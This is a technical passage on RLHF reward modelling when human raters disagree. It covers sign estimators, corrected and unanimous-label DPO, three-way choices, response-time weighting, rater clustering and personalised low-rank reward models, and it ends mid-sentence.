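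The method is slow because it assumes so little. According to *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026), the slower rate "reflects the restriction rather than the estimator". Assuming more smoothness allows a faster rate. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (2026) cites the econometrician Joel Horowitz's result that no method can guarantee a rate faster than $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$, where $s$ measures how smoothly the distribution of the random influences varies. With $s = 1$ this is the cube-root rate. With $s = 2$, halving the error takes 5.7 times the data, and for large $s$ the rate approaches the square root. Horowitz explains in *The ET Interview* (2024) that replacing the step with a smooth curve can nearly achieve the square-root rate when the distributions are smooth enough. Bradley-Terry choice probabilities vary very smoothly with utility,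 so a carefully smoothed sign estimator could probably do better than the cube-root rate.

Standard training already has the faster rate. Liu and colleagues describe how Bradley-Terry estimates approach the true scores at the square-root rate when all raters share one utility function. When raters differ, the estimates converge just as quickly, but to the wrong values. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows this with data from 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. As the sample grew, the angle between the Bradley-Terry fit and the average of the individual fits stopped shrinking at between six and seven degrees.

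A method that converges slowly to the right target eventually becomes more accurate than a biased one, but it may need more data than a developer has. In the detail-and-humour population, standard training is biased by 13 degrees. Suppose that with 10,000 labels, sampling noise adds a typical error of 5 degrees to the standard fit, while the sign estimator has no bias but a typical error of 20 degrees. The standard fit is then closer, with a total error of about 14 degrees. With 80,000 labels, the sign estimator's error falls to 10 degrees, while the standard fit is still 13 degrees off.

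### Making the loss trainable

Neural networks learn through small weight adjustments that reduce the loss. This doesn't work with the sign loss, because a tiny change in the scores usually reverses no pair and so leaves the loss unchanged. Finding the best weights is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the step with a steep S-shaped curve, $\operatorname{sign}(t) \approx 2\sigma(\lambda t)-1$. The loss for one label becomes

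$$1 - 2\,\sigma\Big(\lambda\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the main difference from ordinary reward-model training is that this method maximises the average predicted probability of the labels instead of the average log probability. The log loss has no upper limit, but this loss can't exceed 1, so one confidently wrong prediction has limited influence. During training, $\lambda$ rises gradually from 1 to 15. A score gap of 0.1 counts as 0.05 at the start and 0.64 at the end, while a step function would count it as 1.

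This makes the method easy to add to existing software, but the theorem covers only the exact minimum of the original loss. The smoothed loss can have several local minima, and training may stop at a poor one. Horowitz also points out that an estimator with a fixed amount of smoothing isn't consistent for Manski's model, so stopping at 15 may leave some bias.

Machine-learning practitioners often avoid such difficulties by replacing a step with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, which has no misleading valleys. One of the usual choices, the log loss, would bring back the standard method. A convex loss is guaranteed to find the same answer as the step only if the model is flexible enough to fit the choice probabilities, and a single set of scores often can't fit those of a mixed population.

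### A test on simulated raters

Measuring the error requires knowing the true average utility, which no dataset of human comparisons reveals, so Aouad and colleagues simulated a population in which they could calculate it. They selected 200 "digital twins" from a collection of over 2,500, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave each twin's survey summary to GPT-4o-mini and asked which of two assistant replies that person would find more helpful, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option rather than a single choice. For one pair of replies to someone with a mean boss, one twin had an 85% chance of choosing the first reply and another had a 50% chance.

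They then fitted a vector of 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth. Finally, they simulated anonymous labels from these personas and used the labels to train a reward model with each loss.

| | Standard loss | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from average utility | 12–13% | about 8% |

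The improvement in ranking is the more useful figure. An error of 41 degrees misorders only 8% of pairs here. It would misorder 23% if feature differences pointed equally often in every direction, but real answers presumably differ mostly along directions that the fit gets right. It is unclear how much data these results are based on. The headline figures are for 200,000 labels, but the paper's sampling procedure has 4,000 simulated users label five pairs each, which yields 20,000.

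The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts raters into groups by expectation-maximisation and fits a reward model to each group. That method used information about which labels came from the same rater. With two groups it beat standard training, but it got worse with three or five, perhaps because five labels per rater give little information about a rater's group.

Disagreement among the personas probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with double the spread in the personas' weights, the gap between the two methods widened only from 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points of misordered pairs. It reached 7.0 points when the spread was about three and a half times the original. If disagreement caused most of the original gap, doubling the spread should have widened it more. Some of the gap may arise because one loss trains better than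 the other when estimating 2,880 weights from noisy labels. Running both methods on 200 copies of one persona would show how much.

The simulated raters were also easier to model than people. Their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and their utilities were weighted sums of the same features that the reward model used. On a given pair, two personas' choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Earlier work found that such personas predict a person's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but that doesn't establish how well they predict reactions to a chatbot. A language model playing 200 roles may miss the rare, intense preferences that break the symmetry assumption. Still, nobody imposed symmetry on the personas, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it.

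A later version, which Aouad and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds tests on real human feedback. The sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of raters. This is encouraging for practical use, but the sign loss directly penalises wrong predictions of which answer a rater will choose, so one would expect it to predict well. A reward model can predict most choices correctly and still rank the Pell Grant answer in the wrong place.

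## What more information from each rater makes possible

For some populations, anonymous choices between two answers don't determine average utility. Liu and colleagues list the question of when sparse and conflicting comparisons could determine it among the open statistical problems of RLHF. A developer can learn more about average utility by collecting a little more information from each rater. The easiest step is to record which labels came from the same person. Asking for a choice among three answers, or timing each choice, takes slightly more work, and getting a label from every type of person on every pair takes far more.

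### Two labels from the same person

Standard training takes the win rate to be the logistic function of the average utility gap, which is wrong when people differ. Shirali and colleagues add a correction. Let $m$ be the average utility gap between answers A and B, $\Delta_i$ the gap for person $i$, and $V$ the variance of these gaps across people. Approximating the logistic curve near $m$ by a parabola gives

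$$\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(\Delta_i)] \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

The linear part of the parabola vanishes because people's deviations from the average cancel out. The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to $m$, so disagreement moves the win rate towards 50%.

Anonymous labels can't reveal $V$ in general, because the expected value of any loss on them depends on the population only through its win rates. Two labels from the same person can, because, as before, they reveal the variance of $p_i$, the chance that person $i$ chooses A over B. Here $J_1 = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ is the share who pick A both times and $J_2 = \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ the share who pick A and then B. These add up to the win rate, so

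$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i) = J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2, \qquad V \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\sigma'(m)^2}$$

The second formula uses the slope of the logistic curve to convert variation in choices into variation in utility.

In an earlier example, half the population valued A three points above B and the other half valued it one point below. The average gap is one point, which implies a win rate of 73% under standard training, but the true rate is 61%. Here $J_1$ is 49% and $J_2$ is 12%, which gives a variance estimate of 3.0, below the true variance of 4 because the conversion is only approximate. With that estimate, the corrected formula predicts a win rate of 59%.

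Corrected DPO replaces the usual prediction in its loss with this one. No rater has to judge the same pair twice, because Shirali and colleagues train a second network on any two labels from one person, then evaluate it on the same pair entered twice. The data therefore cost almost nothing extra when raters label many items, as InstructGPT's contractors did, because the developer only needs to keep the rater's identifier. But if the data contain no real repeats, the variance estimate depends on how well the network generalises to repeated pairs.

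The approximation also fails when people differ greatly. If the average gap is one point and the variance is above 16, the corrected "probability" is negative, and Shirali and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number. They tested the correction only in their simulation with 40 answers in a circle, where ordinary DPO favoured the compromise in the middle and corrected DPO favoured the answers with the highest average utility. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the result even closer to the best policy.

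Two labels per person still don't identify average utility. In the earlier population, two thirds of people prefer A by 1 point and one third prefer B by 3.23, so the win rate is 50%, as it would be if everyone were indifferent. A second label distinguishes these two cases, because the raters in this population agree with themselves 71% of the time and indifferent raters only 50%. But swapping A and B would leave the win rate and the self-agreement unchanged, even though A would then have the higher average utility instead of B. The correction doesn't help either, since $\sigma''(0) = 0$.

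A third label from each person would break this tie. In the original population, 31% of people would choose B three times in a row and 26% would choose A three times. Each extra repeat gives information about the shape of the distribution of $p_i$ that can't be obtained by recruiting more people who each give two labels. Aiyer and Shao therefore count combinations of user and task separately from the repeats within each one.

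### Choosing among three answers

Suppose people differ only in how much they like length. In one population, everyone is indifferent to length. In the other, half the people value short, medium and long answers at −2, 0 and 2, and the other half value them at 2, 0 and −2. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair of answers. But when people choose their favourite of all three, the first population chooses each length equally often, while the second mostly chooses short or long.

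| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |

(The percentages use the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a person chooses each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility.)

Pairwise comparisons fail here because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. Two people with exactly opposite tastes together give each answer one win on average, however strong their tastes are. With three answers, people with opposite tastes can still avoid the same answer, as both groups here avoid the medium one.

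Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this holds quite generally. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Choices between pairs then can't identify how the weights are distributed in the population, even with infinitely many raters. A single choice among three from each rater can, by a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It requires that

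- raters' tastes are unrelated to which answers they see,
- the features vary freely, including around the point where all the answers are alike, and
- very extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

Under the same assumptions, a developer can in principle learn the average weights from pairs. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so combining comparisons between almost identical answers comes close to adding up utilities. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which assume that people can value each answer in any way, with no features connecting one answer to another. In practice, noise makes the method difficult. With an average gap of 0.1 points, the better answer wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes 1,600 labels for its lead to reach twice the typical sampling error. Choices among three answers also reveal the spread of tastes, which a developer needs to check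 whether a model serves some people badly.

The extended formula is questionable when two of the three answers are near-duplicates. If a person values A, a paraphrase of A, and B equally, the formula predicts that they will choose B a third of the time, but a real person would probably choose B about half the time. A developer would therefore have to keep near-duplicates out of each set of three.

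To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three types of rater, who chose between phrases describing a personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the types had exactly opposite tastes, and each rater made only one choice. The researchers then trained several models using a method that sorts raters into types, and scored the best model for each type.

| Training data | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
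|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Pairs, sorted into types | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Choices among three, sorted into types | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Plentiful data with known types | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three answers helped the two opposed types, but most of the gap to training with known types remained. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the theorem, because picking the best of three answers shows that it beats two others, so each rater supplied more information than in the runs with pairs.

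The extra information need not take much more of a rater's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that people training simulated agents gave 87% more preferences in the same time with an interface for comparing groups of behaviours than with one for comparing pairs. Reading three long answers may be slower than watching three clips. But InstructGPT's raters already ranked several answers at once, and such a ranking includes the rater's choice among three answers. Developers lose that information when they treat the ranking as a set of unrelated pairs.

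A developer can also learn one person's tastes from pairs alone if that person labels enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of sufficiently different pairs must grow with the number of features. With the 2,880 features in Aouad and colleagues' simulation, each rater would have to label thousands of pairs.

### Timing the choice

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. A person's evidence about two answers starts at zero and moves at random, with a steady drift $v$ towards the answer they value more. The drift equals the person's utility gap. When the evidence reaches a threshold $b$ the person chooses A, and when it reaches $-b$ the person chooses B. The chance of choosing A and the average time $T$ are

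$$P(A) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For an indifferent person the average time is $b^2$. With $b = \tfrac12$, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Compared with an indifferent person, someone with a gap of 1 point then takes 92% as long on average, and someone with a gap of 6 points takes 33% as long.

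In the population where choices split evenly because a majority mildly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B, those who choose B take 70% as long as an indifferent person, and those who choose A take 92%. If the preferences were reversed, the times would be too. So response times can show which answer is better on average, even when each rater is anonymous and gives a single label.

How to combine the times is less obvious. For one person, the drift equals $b$ times the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average time. Applying this formula to pooled data gives slow, nearly indifferent people too much influence. In the example, the pooled choices average zero, so the estimated gap would also be zero, although the true average is −0.41.

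Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan solve this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by weighting every choice by its own time. If $z_i$ is 1 or −1 and $t_i$ is the response time, they estimate the average utility gap as

$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

A person with drift $v$ chooses A more often than B by $\tanh(bv)$ on average. In this model the person's choice is also independent of the time taken. So the estimate is right on average if the weights for that person average $v/\tanh(bv)$. Exactly one smooth function achieves this for every $v$:

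$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge0}\big(c_k^2/t-1\big)\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)b$$

For fast answers this is close to $b/t - 1/b$. The table gives its values for $b = \tfrac12$.

| Response time, as a multiple of an indifferent person's average | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.01 |

The estimate is unbiased whatever the distribution of preferences, but it is noisy because it relies heavily on the fastest answers. When nearly everyone is indifferent, it needs about three times as many labels as an estimate based on the win rate to reach the same precision.

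The weights depend on the threshold $b$, which the developer doesn't know. Choices alone can't reveal it, because they depend only on the product of $b$ and $v$. But over very short times, random movement carries the evidence much further than drift does, so how rare the very fastest answers are depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. Echenique and colleagues measure this with $L(\lambda)$, the average of $e^{-\lambda t_i}$. When $\lambda$ is large, only very fast answers contribute to this average, and $\log L(\lambda)$ is close to $-b\sqrt{2\lambda}$ plus a constant. Subtracting its values at two settings removes the constant:

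$$\tilde b = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

$\lambda$ grows slowly with the number of labels, reaching about 25 at 5,000 labels. The estimated threshold converges to the true threshold, and the resulting estimate of average utility converges to the true average. The method also works when utilities are weighted sums of features. In that case, it regresses the weighted choices on the differences between the answers' features.

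They first tested the method on choices simulated from the drift-diffusion model. Its error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off at the wrong value. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. They then tested it on the real choices, mentioned earlier, between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On these, the Bradley-Terry estimate levels off 6 to 7 degrees from the average of the individual fits, which don't use response times. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the new method's estimate was within about 4 degrees of that average. This is encouraging evidence from real people, but each choice involved only two amounts and a delay, which take seconds to read.

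### Different thresholds and long answers

Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters have the same threshold, but in practice some people are more careful than others. They prove that when thresholds differ, their basic estimator finds the lowest one in the population, which belongs to the least careful raters. The weights are then too small for everyone else. With the lowest threshold in the formula, a mild preference counts for about 65% of its true size when the rater's own threshold is 20% higher, and about 11% when it is twice as high.

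This matters because a bored rater who clicks at random after half a second looks like someone with a very strong preference. Such clicks may cancel out across answers, but they add a lot of noise and lower the estimated threshold, so careful raters' labels count for too little. Estimating a separate threshold for each interface or type of task helps if people within those groups are equally careful, but it doesn't help with differences between people doing the same task.

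Reading time is a bigger problem for language models. The necklace question mentioned earlier had answers of 356 and 53 words. A rater who reads both before starting to decide needs about two minutes at 200 words a minute, or about 80 seconds at 300. That 40-second difference is unrelated to preference, yet it may be longer than the decision itself. Even a small constant delay makes the two-setting formula for the threshold fail, and the value it gives then grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases.

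Echenique and colleagues show how to recover both the threshold and the delay from three settings of $\lambda$, if the delay is the same for every label. They leave random delays to future work. For answers that are hard to read, they suggest adding a feature to the model of utility. That seems unlikely to be enough, because the model uses differences between the two answers' features. If the feature were length, for example, the difference would be zero for two equally long answers, however long they take to read.

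Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, also note that reading time in language tasks may depend on the text. They assume that everyone shares one utility function, so their method addresses sampling noise, not disagreement. When 99.75% of people would make the same choice, a label alone carries about 1% as much information about the utility gap as a label on an evenly matched pair, while a label with its response time carries about 33%. They also designed a loss that is much less sensitive to small errors in the assumed reading time, but they tested it on images.

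Nobody has yet shown that response times improve a language model's training, since the standard preference datasets don't include them. Recording them takes almost no extra work. A developer could make them more informative by showing raters short answers, or by starting the timer after raters confirm they have read both.

### A label from every type

Shirali and colleagues show that if the developer knows which types of people exist, all types are equally common, and each type gives one label on every pair, then the developer can calculate average utility exactly from the cases where all types agree.

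Let $\Delta_u$ be the utility gap between A and B for type $u$. If the types choose independently, they all pick A with probability $\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)$ and all pick B with probability $\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$, so the first probability divided by the second is the exponential of the summed gaps. Therefore

$$P(\text{all pick A} \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) = \sigma(k\,m)$$

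where $k$ is the number of types and $m$ the average gap. The matching loss is ordinary DPO on the unanimous pairs, with the difference in implicit scores multiplied by $k$. It is a consistent estimator of the policy that is best for average utility.

In the example with three lengths of summary, medium beats short 50.3% of the time, although its average utility is a third of a point lower. All three types agree on 9.4% of comparisons between the two. When they do, medium wins only 27% of the time, because the type that loves short summaries hardly ever votes for a medium one. That 27% is $\sigma(-1)$, and dividing −1 by the three types gives the correct average gap of −1/3.

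The method works even in the Pell Grants example, where both the standard loss and the sign estimator choose the wrong answer. Four fifths of students lose 1 point from an answer that mentions the grants, and one fifth gain 5. A developer could represent them with four raters from the larger group and one from the smaller. When all five agree, they choose the answer that mentions the grants 73% of the time, but they agree on only 0.7% of such pairs.

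### Why the loss must ignore disagreements

Shirali and colleagues prove that any consistent loss of this kind has to discard most of the labels, wasteful as that seems. Their proof covers more than three types, but the reason is easiest to see with two.

Call a type's chance of choosing A divided by its chance of choosing B its odds, and write them as $r_1$ and $r_2$. A type's utility gap is the logarithm of its odds, so the average gap depends only on the product $r_1 r_2$. The possible outcomes are that both types choose B, only type 1 chooses A, only type 2 chooses A, or both choose A. They occur in the proportions

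$$1 : r_1 : r_2 : r_1r_2$$

Consider three populations with odds of (1, 1), (4, ¼) and (¼, 4). The product is 1 in each, so A and B are equally good on average, and a consistent loss must be at its minimum when the policy's implicit scores are equal. Suppose each outcome pushes the score of A up or down by some amount. Let $p$ and $q$ be the pushes from the two kinds of disagreement, and $c$ the total push from the unanimous outcomes. For the pushes to balance in every population, we need

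$$p+q+c=0, \qquad 4p+\tfrac14q+c=0, \qquad \tfrac14p+4q+c=0$$

The only solution is $p = q = c = 0$, so disagreements must have no effect on training. The same argument works for any other average gap and any larger number of types.

The result assumes that the loss depends on a pair of answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give them. It also assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and it requires the loss to work for every possible set of utilities. The result does not apply to corrected DPO, which uses a separate estimate of the variance and accepts an approximate answer.

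If the types choose independently and each is evenly split, they all agree with probability $2^{1-k}$.

| Number of types | Usable pairs | Labels per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 80 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5,120 |

With few types, less information is lost than these figures suggest, because a unanimous verdict is more informative than a single label. Near an even split, a unanimous verdict from three types carries nine times as much information about the average gap as one label does. Overall, the method extracts 75% as much information per label with three types as estimating each type's gap separately and averaging, but only 2% as much with ten types.

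### Fine-tuning results and a simpler alternative

Shirali and colleagues tested the loss by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 160,800 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. They replaced the original labels with choices by three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The standard method used one label per pair, from a randomly chosen type. They scored the trained model by how often it ranked a new pair in the order of average utility.

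| | Standard loss | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained with DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The new loss did better in all five repetitions, although for policies the improvement ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't show that the method justifies the extra labels it needs. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing new labels from all three types until all three agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. With evenly split types, this takes 12 labels per pair on average, while the standard method had one. Real raters with firm tastes would also repeat their answers, so they would never agree on many pairs.

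Part of the improvement may also come from cleaner data, which would help even if raters didn't disagree. If all three types were identical and preferred A by one point, a single label would favour A 73% of the time, while three unanimous labels would favour A 95% of the time. Giving the standard method as many labels per pair would show how much of the gain comes from cleaner data.

With either loss, the reward model ranked about 22 percentage points more pairs correctly than the policy did. Switching between the losses made a smaller difference. So in this test, training a reward model mattered more than restricting the data to unanimous labels.

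That fits the alternative Shirali and colleagues recommend, in which the developer trains a separate reward model for each type, averages their scores, and uses the average to relabel the pairs. The developer can then train a policy on the new labels with DPO, without reinforcement learning. This method uses every label, because a disagreement between two types is evidence about each type's utilities, and the types don't all have to judge the same pairs. However, the developer has to train and store several models, and needs some way to tell which type each rater belongs to, such as a questionnaire.

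## Sharing data between raters: groups and personal reward models

Training a separate reward model for each type of rater works only if each type supplies enough labels. Data become very scarce if every person gets their own model. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single model trained on everybody's labels has little sampling noise, but it is biased because it fits the wrong target for most people. Training on one person's labels removes that bias but leaves too few labels to estimate the person's preferences accurately.

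### Where a personal model starts to win

Suppose raters compare long answers with short ones. On average they choose the long answer half the time, but individuals' chances of choosing it vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A pooled model predicts 50% for everyone, so its typical error for a person is 15 points, however many people give labels. If we instead estimate each person's chance from the share of long answers among their own $n$ labels, the typical error is about $48/\sqrt{n}$ points.

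A developer can also blend the two estimates:

$$\hat p_i = w\,(\text{own share}) + (1-w)\,(\text{pool average}), \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + s^2/\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $s^2$ is the average variance of a single label from one person. In this example $s^2/\tau^2$ is about 10.

| Labels per person | Pooled model | Own labels only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 24 | 13 |
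| 10 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| 40 | 15 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 15 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

(Typical errors in percentage points.)

The crossover comes at ten labels. If people's chances had a standard deviation of only 5 points, it would come at 99, because the pooled model would be nearly right for most people. With the right weight, the blend beats both alternatives at every sample size. *PEBS* applies this kind of blending to raters' use of the rating scale. Liu and colleagues connect the general problem to hierarchical and random-effects models, which statisticians have long used to pool data from partly similar groups.

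This example has one number to learn per person, but a reward model can have thousands, and the crossover rises roughly in proportion. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average participant in PRISM had only 5.7 conversations. Personal models are therefore practical only if most of what each one needs can be learned from other people's data.

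### Sorting raters into types

The simplest way to share data is to assume that there are only a few types of rater and train one model for each. The developer doesn't know which raters belong to which type, so the types have to be estimated along with the models. Expectation-maximisation (EM) does this by starting with a guess, then alternating between fitting the models to the guessed types and using the models to update the guesses. Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with DPO.

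The method starts with $K$ copies of the language model and a rough grouping of the raters. In the first half of each round, it calculates how likely each rater is to belong to each type:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{label}_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{label}_{ij})}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the raters, and $P_k(\text{label}_{ij})$ is the probability that type $k$'s model gives to rater $i$'s $j$-th choice. Suppose two equally common types choose long answers 80% and 20% of the time. A rater who picks the long answer once has an 80% chance of being the first type. After three long choices out of four, the chance is 94%.

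In the second half of the round, the method sets each type's share to the average of its $\gamma_{ik}$ over raters and retrains each type's model by DPO, weighting rater $i$'s labels by $\gamma_{ik}$. Better models give better assignments in the next round, and the rounds repeat until the results settle.

Park and colleagues use a cruder version that puts each rater in exactly one group. Their algorithm starts with random groups, each with its own model. In each round, it picks a few raters at random, moves each one to the group whose model best fits their labels, and then trains every model a little further.

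Both methods need the developer to choose the number of types. EM also assumes that the prompts a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's type, and a poor initial grouping can lead it to a poor final one. (Whether the labels can reveal the types at all depends on what raters are asked, as the previous section explained.)

Grouping raters can't improve predictions much when the groups mostly agree. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 opinion-poll questions in line with the real responses from their country. Averaged over the four countries, a single DPO model predicted 73.0% of choices and the EM method predicted 73.5%. Models trained with each rater's country known reached only 74.0%.

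Real people also don't fall into neat types. Park and colleagues prove an error bound for clustering that includes a term they call label discrepancy, which measures how differently a reward function can fit one person's labels and their whole cluster's labels. Collecting more labels doesn't shrink this term. Using more clusters does, but it leaves fewer people in each cluster to learn from. The rest of the bound falls only as the fourth root of the number of labels per person, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Park and colleagues attribute this slow rate partly to their method of proof, so clustering may do better in practice.

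### A few shared dimensions of taste

Another approach allows everyone to be different, but only along a few dimensions. One person might care mostly about brevity and a little about warmth, and another the reverse. Person $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi(x,y)$$

where $\psi$ turns an answer into $k$ numbers, the same for everybody, and $\theta_i$ holds the person's $k$ weights. The language model supplies a much longer list of $d$ features, from which training has to find the $k$ useful combinations.

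Park and colleagues fit $\psi$ and all the weight vectors jointly, by maximum likelihood on all raters' labels. Suppose there are 1,000 raters with 50 labels each, 1,000 features, and five shared dimensions. Separate models would have a million parameters, or 20 for every label. The shared model has 10,000 parameters, or one for every five labels, with 5,000 for the dimensions and 5,000 for the raters' weights.

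They then limit how much utility person $i$ loses by getting the learned policy $\hat\pi_i$ instead of the best one, $\pi_i^*$. Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, the loss is at most about

$$C_i \sqrt{\frac{k\,M}{N N_p} + \frac{k + \log(N/\delta)}{N_p}}$$

with $N$ raters and $N_p$ labels from each.

- $C_i$ measures how well the answers in the data cover those the best policy would give. It is large if raters never saw anything like the answers person $i$ would like most.
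- $kM/(NN_p)$ is the cost of learning the shared model. $M$ measures how many different reward models the data have to choose between, on a logarithmic scale. All $NN_p$ labels help to reduce this cost.
- $(k+\log(N/\delta))/N_p$ is the cost of learning the person's own weights, which only that person's labels can reduce. The logarithm is the price of a guarantee that covers all $N$ people at once with probability $1-\delta$.

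If the shared dimensions are linear combinations of the original features, $M$ is roughly $dk + Nk$, and the term for the shared dimensions becomes $dk^2/(NN_p) + k^2/N_p$. In the example, both parts equal 0.5. Ten times as many raters would reduce only the first part to 0.05, while ten times as many labels from each rater would reduce both to 0.05.

Park and colleagues also prove that under any method, a person loses at least about $\sqrt{k/N_p}$ in the worst case, however many other people have given labels. Their guarantee for the linear case is worse than this lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, and they leave open whether the gap can be closed.

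The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Everyone's utility must be a weighted sum of the same $k$ dimensions, and the data must determine those dimensions up to a rotation. The raters' weight vectors must spread evenly over all $k$ directions. If nobody in the pool cares about humour, the model can't learn from their labels which answers are funny, so it can't serve a newcomer who cares a lot about humour.

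### Learning a newcomer's taste from a few examples

For a new user, Park and colleagues freeze the shared dimensions and fit only the $k$ weights. With three or four labels even this is risky, because the weights that fit best may be extreme. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead train the model to learn well from very few labels. They write each person's reward as a weighted sum of two base reward functions and use each training user as a practice case:

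1. The model starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes one small step that reduces the loss on a tenth of the user's labels, $w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_i(w_0)$.
2. It tests the new weights $w_i$ on the user's other labels.
3. It changes $w_0$ and the base functions so that the same small step would have given better predictions.

This is a form of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). A newcomer's weights start at $w_0$ and are updated with the same kind of step. The starting weights act much like the pool average in the earlier blend, since a few labels can move a person's weights only a short way from them. When Cai and colleagues instead fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63%, below that of a pooled model.

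Lee and colleagues estimate how certain the model should be about each person. A network converts each labelled comparison into a guess $\mu_j$ about where the person's tastes lie, along with a variance $\sigma_j^2$. The combined estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

so clear evidence counts for more than vague evidence, and the uncertainty shrinks as labels arrive. The person's weights then depend on how close this estimate is to each of several styles learned from the whole pool. Calculating the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that have to run an optimisation.

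A language model could also infer a person's tastes from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple transformer can fail at this even with unlimited examples. The transformer averages the person's choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, which gives strong preferences too little weight, as in standard training. A utility gap of 4 points moves the average choice only about twice as far from an even split as a gap of 1 point does, so no fixed multiplier is right for both.

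Sun and colleagues remove the bias by adding response times, and conclude that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient. Their theorem supports a narrower conclusion because it covers only a single layer with simplified attention. Enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, so a network that can perform a logistic fit would not have this bias.

### When variety among users makes learning cheap

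A system that learns while in use normally has to explore, which means sometimes giving people worse answers. If it always gives the answer it currently rates highest, it may never learn that a user would have preferred another. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that a varied population can make deliberate exploration unnecessary, because different users' choices give different information about the shared dimensions.

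In each round of Kang's model, a random user asks a question, the system draws several answers from its current policy for that user, and the user picks one. The system then refits the shared dimensions and everyone's weights to all the choices so far. Regret is the total utility lost over all rounds because the answer the system ranked first wasn't the user's favourite.

Kang's condition is that users' weights span every direction in the shared dimensions that could change someone's best answer. To see what this requires, let $g$ be the error in the shared description of an answer and $\lambda_i$ the weights of user $i$. The condition uses the quantity

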